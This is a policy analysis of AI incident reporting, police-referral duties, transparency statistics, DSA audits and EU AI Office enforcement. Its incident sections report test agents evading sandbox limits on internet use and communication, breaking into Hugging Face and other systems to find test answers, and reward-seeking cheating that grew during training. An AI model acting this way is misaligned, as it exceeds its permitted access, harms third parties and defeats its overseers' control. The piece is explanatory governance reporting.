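Van Dort proposes a duty modelled on the duty to report child abuse material. Companies would report to a central tipline the conversations that their algorithms flag as serious threats. An expert body would decide which ones to pass to the police, so companies would no longer make the hardest judgements alone. Canada's government and OpenAI reportedly discussed a similar arrangement in February, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged ChatGPT conversations.

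The case for a duty to report rests on attacks like Tumbler Ridge, where a company saw a warning that the police did not. Giansante argues that companies will keep tending not to act if they set their own thresholds and face no consequences for mistakes. A report in June 2025 might have led the police to visit the family and ask about weapons in the home. But nobody knows what they would have found eight months before the attack, or whether they would have had grounds to act. In *Tarasoff*, the police received a warning in time, but it did not prevent the woman's death.

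The strongest objection to Van Dort's version is the number of reports it would produce. As with other rare harms, most automated flags would be false. If OpenAI's software flagged only one in 100,000 weekly users, the tipline would get about 10,000 reports a week from OpenAI alone, which now refers about 15 a week. The experts would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of novelists, gamers and people angry with their boss. Companies would also have little reason to hold back weak reports if the law punished them only for failing to report.

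A narrower duty could require a company to send a case to the expert body whenever a trained reviewer, rather than an algorithm, recommends a referral, even if the company's leaders disagree. This would produce far fewer reports and, based on what has been published, would have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. Companies might respond by discouraging reviewers from recommending referrals, so a regulator would need to check samples of the cases the companies closed.

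OpenAI has warned about the danger of sending police to people who have broken no law. Officers who arrive expecting a gunman may frighten someone who only wrote a dark story, and the encounter can turn violent. Expert screening would reduce such visits but couldn't eliminate them. An innocent person can also be detained for weeks. If the Brazilian farmer's lawyer is right, his client spent 54 days in custody for something he was never going to do.

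Referrals may also stop people from seeking help. A man frightened by his own thoughts of hurting his family might talk to a chatbot because he is ashamed to tell anyone else. If he believes the company might report him to the police, he may tell nobody. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* argued similarly that patients would stop confiding in their therapists and that violence could increase as a result.

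OpenAI tries to limit this effect by treating self-harm differently from threats to others, but the two can overlap, as they did in Tumbler Ridge. The company could reassure more users by publishing examples of what it does and doesn't refer to the police. Saying that a violent fantasy alone isn't enough for a referral would tell a would-be attacker little about how to avoid detection, and someone determined to hide a plan can already run an open model on their own computer.

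## Reporting serious incidents to regulators

Unlike a police referral, which reports what a user may do, an incident report to a regulator concerns the company's own model and the harm it may have helped to cause. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with similar duties.

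### From an alert to a report

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that manages servers, and the agent deletes the operating schedule of a hospital in Lyon.

A developer may learn of a serious incident from its own monitoring or from a later phone call. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also commits companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Some harms leave no trace in a company's systems, so it may learn of a death, for example, only from a newspaper.

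An engineer on duty then gives the event a severity rating, which mainly determines how many people stop other work to respond. A high rating doesn't mean the law requires a report. If the agent had entered a bank's network and left without changing or taking anything, the security staff might treat it as an emergency while the lawyers found nothing to report.

To contain the damage, staff stop the agent, cancel its login details and check whether it has deleted other customers' files. They also save the logs, because they will later have to report what inputs the agent received and which safeguards failed. If the hospital chose zero data retention, the developer may have no logs to save. According to a recital in the Code, such information is often scattered and easily lost, so companies need to start recording it before an incident.

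Meanwhile, the lawyers compare the facts with each legal definition. If the hospital restores its schedule from a backup by noon, the disruption wasn't "irreversible", so the EU's two-day deadline for critical infrastructure doesn't apply. If a patient died because surgeons postponed an operation, a ten-day deadline applies. It may take weeks to find out why the patient died, but under the Code the company must report a causal link that it suspects "with reasonable likelihood", without waiting for certainty.

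The first report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company can leave gaps if it says what it doesn't know yet. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of doing so. It keeps the records for at least five years. The Commission has published a template for these reports, though the law firm act legal suggests in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the template should have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

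### The legal regimes side by side

| Law | What is reportable | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the Code | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Nothing, unless someone chooses to disclose it |
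| AI Act, Article 73 | The same four harms, caused by a high-risk system | Providers of high-risk systems | The national authority where the incident happened | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Nothing routinely |
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Developers of frontier models, whatever their revenue | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
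| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | Large frontier developers | The state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Yearly reports by the regulator |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition vague or undefined. The Code doesn't define them either, but it does give each type of harm its own deadline, which runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

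- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

A hack therefore has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because other organisations can still protect themselves while the hacker is at work.

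It is not entirely clear when Article 73 takes effect. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave the date as August 2026. The Digital Omnibus then postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but the European Union's published list of postponed provisions doesn't include Article 73. The duty may therefore be formally in force, but it has little to apply to until those sections start to take effect in December 2027.

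California's definition depends much more on physical harm. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm
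- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

The 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already fits one of these descriptions, so it does not create a duty to report every user who seems about to hurt someone.

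### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on several of its models to test how well they could hack. It meant the agents to work without internet access and, for the most part, without contact with one another, but they got around both limits and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of "tens of thousands of automated actions".

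OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model, never intended for release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and several kinds of login details. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers.

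The main dates show how long a company can have signs of an incident without recognising it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service; the security team opens an incident, and tests later resume |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
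| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Another team had partly detected the problem by late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what that team had seen. They treated the problem as a security fault in one service. When their staff rebuilt that service, they also wiped the agents' messages, and within days the agents had found another way to communicate. A better severity rating in early July might have prevented the break-in.

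### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published its first account of the incident, a preliminary one, on 21 July. In updates a week later, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the research model and that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, as well as METR and Redwood Research, which study AI safety. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day.

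The August account includes the kind of root cause analysis that the Code asks for in a final report. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on test questions that might have no solution. Of the 898 questions, 198 had never been answered correctly by any of its models, and these accounted for 93% of the questions that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI also found that attempts to cheat and to communicate without permission had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. It responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of what models write while they reason.

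OpenAI's public account of the break-in was unusually detailed, and none of the reporting laws required it. OpenAI also notified the AI Office, but that report isn't public. If the Code's five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had until about 25 July to report, counting from the day it linked its models to the break-in. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The public account doesn't show whether OpenAI gave the regulator enough information, or whether it did so on time.

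### Did the law require a report?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting, If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be.

The Act's definition helps explain how both can be true, because it depends on the resulting harm and not on how badly a developer lost control. At Hugging Face, the agents took private data. If any of it concerned identifiable people, the incident arguably breached data protection duties, which exist to protect a fundamental right. If the same agents had entered the same servers and found only public files, OpenAI's failure would have been just as serious, but none of the four harms would clearly have occurred.

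Fischer and Presta doubt that even the Hugging Face incident qualifies as a serious incident. Nobody died or was hurt, critical infrastructure kept working, and they see no breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but aren't binding.

The Code sets a deadline for reporting such breaches, which suggests that its drafters thought they were covered. But under its glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that the five-day deadline applies only to a breach that also causes one of the four harms. This would be awkward for OpenAI to argue, since it signed the Code and did file a report. The argument would be more useful to a company that didn't want to report a breach.

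Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that stay in-house, so developers should not assume a model is exempt because they never sold it. The Code's reporting commitment also covers a model's whole life, including development. The question matters less in this case because a released model was also involved.

California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Three of California's four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth, deception by a model, comes closest to fitting because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. But a prosecutor would have to show that they did so by deceiving OpenAI, and that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

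### Other incidents and the Commission's questions

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes them as similar to what happened at OpenAI and, later, at Google. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing login details that it treated as allowed by the test. All of these were failures to keep a test inside its limits, and the definitions distinguish between them only by their consequences.

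The companies have been inconsistent about whom they tell and when. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to inform the public about the Gemini incident, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. They also report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

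Yet OpenAI also filed a serious incident report with the Commission over a much less harmful event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, finds it hard to match this event to any of the four harms. Hennis suggests that one reason to file anyway is that, under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". A company that has just promised to disclose more would also look bad if it read the definition narrowly.

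In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website after the practice form it had been asked to fill in failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself told the government. The applications did no obvious damage, so neither the EU's definition nor California's would clearly have required a report. But a model that submits real forms by mistake could do serious harm on a bank's or hospital's website, and a regulator would probably want to know about such a mistake before it caused harm.

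In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, following the formal requests that the AI Office made in August. Uuk summarises reporting by Maximilian Henning of the news site Rapporteur, according to which the Commission asked:

- how many incidents there had been
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
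- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission's first question is how many incidents there were, which it would hardly need to ask if the reporting duty had given it a full list. The companies may have left out incidents they thought the definition didn't cover, though the Commission may simply want to check.

The US government has no clear reporting law, but it has started to ask for reports. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

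### Three ordinary trust and safety cases

Most trust and safety cases involve a person using a chatbot, not an escaped agent. The table applies the same definitions to three of these cases. It omits Article 73 because none of the products is a high-risk system.

| Event | Reportable under Article 55? | Reportable in California or New York? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's suicide after long chats | Probably, within 10 days, if the model's answers may have contributed | Almost certainly not | Whether the user would have died anyway |
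| A violent attack by a banned user | Only if the model's answers helped | Not at the usual scale | The attacker's own decisions |
| A large fraud operation | Unclear; within 15 days if lost money counts as serious harm to property | Only above $1 billion, with the AI acting largely alone | The scammers' other tools |

#### A suicide

Suppose a man in Ghent kills himself after four months of conversations with ChatGPT. His sister finds messages in which the chatbot discouraged him from telling her how he felt, and she writes to OpenAI.

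Under the EU's definition, a death is a serious incident only if an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI led to it. Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), a malfunction causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The Commission wrote the guidance for high-risk systems, but it interprets the same definition. Its examples of malfunctions include "unexpected system behaviour", which could describe a chatbot that advises a suicidal man to keep quiet.

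The link can also be indirect. The law firm Jones Walker gives the example of a doctor who acts on a system's incorrect medical analysis. The patient's injury counts even though a person made the final decision. A user's decision to end his life is harder to trace to a chatbot, because he may have been ill for years or had other reasons, and nobody can test whether better answers during those four months would have changed his decision.

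Under the Code, OpenAI would need only a reasonable suspicion of the link, not proof, so it would probably have ten days from the sister's letter to report the death. If the chatbot had answered well throughout, the death would not be a serious incident.

OpenAI's lawyers might still hesitate about reporting. The company denies in court that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, and reporting a suspected causal link in a similar case would be hard to reconcile with that defence. The Code's provision that a report isn't an admission doesn't bind an American judge, who might let a family's lawyers see the report. Act legal also says it remains to be seen whether the provision will hold in practice.

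If the man had instead confided in the companion app made by Brambleway, the imaginary company from earlier sections, no report would be due. Brambleway doesn't provide a model with systemic risk, and its app isn't classed as high-risk. Makers of companion apps with few safeguards are therefore among the companies least likely to have to report a death.

In California, one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. A lawyer could try to call the chatbot's advice a "loss of control" that caused a death, but that would stretch the term a long way.

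#### An attack by a banned user

The person who killed several people at Tumbler Ridge had opened a second account after a company banned their first for violent messages. Whether a case like this counts as a serious incident depends on what the model did.

The words "in its concrete form" matter if the chatbot gave the attacker specific advice. Without that advice, the attack might still have happened, but perhaps at another time or with fewer victims. Under the draft's test, the advice could then count as a cause of the harm that did occur, and the company would have ten days to report the incident after learning of its model's involvement.

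If the chatbot refused every dangerous request, the case for reporting is weak. The company's staff may have been wrong not to call the police, but their mistake isn't a malfunction of an AI system. The company's software for spotting banned users who return may also have failed. That software could itself be an AI system, but Article 55 concerns the general-purpose model, which may be separate from it. The DSA's duty to tell the authorities about threats to life is separate and could have applied months before the attack.

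The US state laws would rarely help, because an attack with eight victims falls well short of the 50 in their definition of catastrophic risk.

#### A fraud operation

Fraud is the hardest of the three to fit into the EU's definition. Suppose a group uses ChatGPT to write and translate messages to thousands of victims in Italy and Spain, who lose €20 million in total. The model works as it should, and each translation is accurate.

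The Act covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, and the Commission's draft says that the two aren't strictly separate, so misuse of a working model isn't obviously excluded. It is also unclear whether money sent to a scammer counts as serious harm to property. Causation is the biggest problem, because the group could have used another translation tool and its staff did the persuading on other services. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the victims would have lost their money even without ChatGPT. That argument would be weaker if an AI agent had run the whole fraud, including finding the victims and keeping the conversations going.

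California's law covers some theft by deception, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage. The fake dating service that OpenAI found in Cambodia seemed to take thousands of dollars a day, and at $5,000 a day it would need more than 500 years to reach that threshold.

### What regulators do with the reports

A regulator can learn more from incident reports if other countries collect the same information. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up a common reporting framework, and the Commission says it is trying to align its approach to Article 73 with this framework. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet.

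Regulators have so far published very little about the reports they receive. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had reported the German wiki but, Hennis notes, did not give the date of the report or the article of the Act that required it. California's first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. It may contain little, because no escape by an AI agent has yet clearly met the state's definition, according to Fischer and Presta.

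GovAI, a research organisation, points out that the public learned about the recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, the hacked companies and the developers themselves. It wants mandatory reports to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

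The proposal on near misses would make the biggest difference. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies must take near misses into account when they reassess their risks, and must include any related patterns in a report on a serious incident, but they don't have to report a near miss by itself. If they had been required to, OpenAI might have had to tell the AI Office in early summer that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

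The same rule could be unworkable for chatbots. Roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users a week may show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to only one in a thousand of them, OpenAI would have about 1,500 near misses to report every week from this kind of harm alone. A regulator could ask for regular statistics on dangerous answers and a separate report whenever an agent gets out of its permitted environment, since this is still rare enough for someone to read each report.

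## Published figures, audits and regulators' requests for information

Most figures that AI companies publish are counts of their own actions, such as bans or reports. Outsiders can rarely use them to judge whether the safeguards work.

### Counts, estimates and error rates

Two chatbot companies could publish the same number of fraud bans with very different results. Suppose each bans 10,000 accounts for fraud in six months. The first has 12,000 fraudsters among its users, and 9,500 of its bans are correct, so it catches about four in five fraudsters and wrongly bans 500 people. The second has 100,000 fraudsters, and only 5,000 of its bans are correct, so it catches one in twenty and wrongly bans 5,000 people.

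To tell them apart, a reader needs an estimate of the harm's prevalence, or how common it is. A company can get one by having trained people check a random sample of conversations, including those its software didn't flag. This is harder for rare harms. If 1 in 100,000 conversations shows a user planning violence, a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain none, so the company has to check more of the conversations its classifiers score as suspicious and then adjust the estimate for that oversampling.

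A reader also needs to know what share of enforcement actions were wrong and what share of violations the company missed. The company can estimate the first by rechecking a random sample of bans. Appeals are a poor substitute because most banned users never appeal.

The number of reports a company files also doesn't show whether the reports are useful. In a letter to US senator Chuck Grassley, xAI wrote that NCMEC had told the company in late 2025 that its child abuse reports lacked details useful to the police. By 10 January 2026, xAI had resubmitted reports for 28,255 users.

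### What six companies publish

The table shows some of the main figures from five large developers and Character.AI, the companion service. Where the table has a dash, a figure may still exist elsewhere, such as in a regulatory filing.

| Company | Counts of actions | How common harm is | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Government requests, child abuse reports, one quarter's police referrals, DSA actions | Estimates of users in distress, from 2025 | None on its main transparency page |
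| Anthropic | Bans, appeals, government requests, child abuse reports, DSA actions | None on its main transparency page | Reversed bans, but no error rate |
| Google | Government requests and child abuse reports across its services | Share of YouTube views that go to videos breaking the rules | Videos put back after an appeal |
| Meta | Government requests; content removed from Facebook and Instagram | Prevalence of some violations on Facebook and Instagram | Content restored after removal |
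| xAI | Some figures on child abuse reports, in the letter to Grassley | – | – |
| Character.AI | Child abuse reports, through NCMEC; crisis referrals due from July 2027 | – | – |

Google's and Meta's prevalence figures come from their older businesses. They show that a large company can estimate how common a harm is, but a figure for YouTube videos does not measure how often Gemini gives a dangerous answer. OpenAI's estimates are about a chatbot, but they do not measure the quality of its answers. Developers' system cards give error rates only for test prompts that the developers chose.

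Even the counts are hard to compare between companies. For instance, Anthropic's DSA figures include the web addresses that its outside search provider blocks at its direction, which a count of banned users would not include.

Outsiders can at least check whether a company's published figures add up. Anthropic divides its child abuse reports for the first half of 2026 into hash matches, 2,018 reports from a classifier for new images, and 193 about grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. The three groups add up to 254 fewer than the total. The company doesn't explain the difference, which may have a simple cause, such as reports that fit none of the groups.

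### Government requests for user data

Even a clear rise in the number of government requests for user data can prove little. OpenAI separates requests for "non-content" data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details, from requests for content, which covers what the user typed or uploaded and the model's answers. Authorities typically use a subpoena for non-content data and a search warrant for content. In an emergency, they can ask for data without either.

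| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total rose about 2.6-fold between the last two periods, from 309 to 794. The number of weekly ChatGPT users grew much more slowly, from about 800 million in October 2025 to about a billion in September 2026, so new users explain only a small part of the rise. The most likely explanation is that more investigators have learned that chatbot records can be evidence and how to ask for them.

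The rise in requests doesn't show that ChatGPT users are committing more crimes, because an investigator may request data from a victim's account, or ask in 2026 about something that happened in 2024. The rise also doesn't show how many people were affected, since one request can cover several accounts. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data in response to 146 requests, which covered 307 accounts.

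OpenAI's figures don't show whether the company has become more willing to hand over data. It disclosed data for 75% of non-content requests in late 2024, according to its report for that period, and for 65% a year later. For content requests the share rose from 77% to 83%, but the 77% is based on only 13 requests. The headline figures for 2026 give only the number of requests received. A low share could mean that a company resists bad requests, or that the police often ask about people who have no account.

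Some demands are not in the table. US law allows companies to report national security requests only in broad ranges, and OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249. Requests in civil lawsuits go through a separate process, which OpenAI (2026) describes, and can be far larger than a police request. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations.

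For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 2 content requests, 20 non-content requests and no emergency requests. It provided data for 7 of the 20, a much lower share than OpenAI's. The lower share might reflect stricter review, but Anthropic also encourages governments to go directly to its business customers, and 20 requests are too few to tell. The two companies also count accounts differently. OpenAI counts those whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic gives a number of accounts for each type of request, whether or not it provided data.

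These figures mostly show how often the state asks for a company's records, and none of them measures trust and safety. A company with excellent safeguards could receive more requests than a careless one.

### Audits under the DSA

From January 2027, ChatGPT's search function will come under the DSA's rules on independent audits. Article 37 requires a designated service to pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the DSA's due diligence duties and with any codes of conduct it has joined, and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

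The first platforms published their audits in late 2024. The auditors, many of them large accounting firms, found that platforms met many of their duties but gave negative opinions on others. They sometimes gave no conclusion on a duty because the Commission was already investigating it. This caution left the public with the least information about the most important duties.

Critics object that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Article 37 reduces this conflict by barring firms that have recently sold the company related services and by limiting how many consecutive years a firm can do the audit. The lack of a standard is probably a bigger problem. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but nobody has agreed how much harm can remain on a platform before its safeguards no longer count as "effective". The auditor can confirm that staff met,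 wrote an assessment and tested a filter, but may have to use a benchmark the company proposed to judge whether the filter is good enough.

OpenAI could make its first audit more useful by giving the auditor a random sample of its decisions to recheck. The auditor could then publish an error rate, which most readers would find more informative than a "positive" result.

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. If the auditors only check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a vague framework will make the audit easier to pass.

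### Access for researchers

Article 40 of the DSA lets outsiders investigate questions that the company didn't choose. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access for its study of Google's AI Overviews.

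Researchers will learn less from public data about ChatGPT than about a social network because little of ChatGPT is public. They can collect shared conversations, but people choose which ones to share, and few would share one about a suicide attempt. The important requests will therefore be for internal data, such as how often ChatGPT cites each news site or how often a classifier misses dangerous messages in Estonian. OpenAI could provide totals without revealing anyone's conversations. It can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness.

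Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI must also publish a repository of the advertisements it shows. Researchers will be able to see who paid for an advertisement and the main criteria for choosing its audience, but not the conversations in which it appeared. Without those conversations, they won't be able to tell whether a lender was reaching people who had just confided that they were in debt.

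Companies don't always cooperate. The Commission fined X €120 million partly because X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

Researchers can also test a product without the company's help. In a 2026 assessment quoted by Lawfare, Common Sense Media found that Grok had "sexually explicit conversations with teenage users". Such a test can prove that a failure is possible, but measuring how often it happens requires the company's records.

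### Whistleblowers and the states

Employees may know about a failure that no audit would find. California's SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation.

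This would have done little for the OpenAI employees who disagreed over the Tumbler Ridge account. The attack was too small to count as a catastrophic risk, and most enforcement reviewers don't assess the risks that the law covers. The law also doesn't protect employees who go to the press, although much of what the public knows about that disagreement came from whistleblowers who did. Other employment laws may help, but they often protect only employees who report a breach of the law, and OpenAI probably broke no law by staying silent.

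State attorneys general can also demand documents. In June 2026 a coalition of them sent OpenAI a broad subpoena about advertising, user engagement, data handling and effects on minors and older people, according to PR Times' *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. These subjects suggest that the states are relying more on general consumer protection law than on the new laws for frontier models.

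Under SB 53, the attorney general has to find out whether a developer follows its published framework. xAI (2025) states that its framework complies with the law. A reader can check whether the framework contains the required sections, but would need inside information to know whether staff follow it.

### The AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission didn't name the companies.

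Many of the questions were about copyright. The Commission wrote to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they:

- prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
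- give outside evaluators access, and respond to safety advice from outsiders
- monitor how people use a model after its release.

AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the Commission's requests for information as a step before a possible investigation. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, so receiving one is not a sign of guilt.

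The public has seen neither the full questions nor the answers. That was also true of earlier requests under the DSA, such as those the Commission sent in March 2024 to Bing, Facebook, Google Search and five other services about the risks of generative AI. Agence Europe reported those requests in *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising*.

### From questions to inspections

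If a company doesn't answer a request for information, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company. Before the EU AI Office orders a company to act, the company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The Office could check a company's claims directly by testing the model itself or through independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand a model's weights, source code and the same access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn which tests they ran. In an urgent case with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

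The Office has few people to do this. According to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), technology commissioner Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit in late July. By either count, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Outside experts can help, but few people are qualified to evaluate the strongest models, and many of these experts have probably worked for the companies that make the models.

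The cases of OpenAI and Anthropic show how the Office moves from questions to a possible investigation. Both companies told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public knew, according to officials quoted on Euronext. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews, reports that the Office then found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent them requests about the incidents.

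On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts research, so the companies may argue that the Act doesn't cover models that escaped from a test. The Commission may answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of that research.

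### Declarations, secrecy and cost

The Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' "self-declarations". According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much compute a company used and how its model performed in tests. The company itself calculates the compute figure, which determines whether its model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

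Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, thinks that access to models won't be enough, because companies also decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible while leaving them to the companies. It would cost little and help the AI Office notice when two companies draw opposite conclusions from similar results. Hungary has proposed going much further by putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

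Companies object that disclosure can reveal trade secrets. xAI has sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, arguing that it takes their trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the US Constitution. Sokhansanj (2026) calls the law "modest on its face" in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. If courts accept these arguments, states may find it harder to require companies to publish their error rates.

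Security is a good reason for secrecy in some cases. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without safeguards, so every outside expert with access to the weights adds some risk. The EU regulation requires experts to have security procedures, but these also have to withstand governments' attempts to steal the model. Details of how a company detects requests for help with weapons or links scammers' accounts should also go only to regulators and auditors.

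The argument for secrecy is much weaker for error rates. A scammer who learns that 4% of a company's bans are wrong still doesn't know how to avoid a ban. Measuring the rate also takes a large company little work. Rechecking a random sample of 5,000 bans, at five minutes each, would take about 420 hours and would give Anthropic a fairly precise estimate of how many of its 11.4 million bans were mistakes. A start-up could check a few hundred instead.

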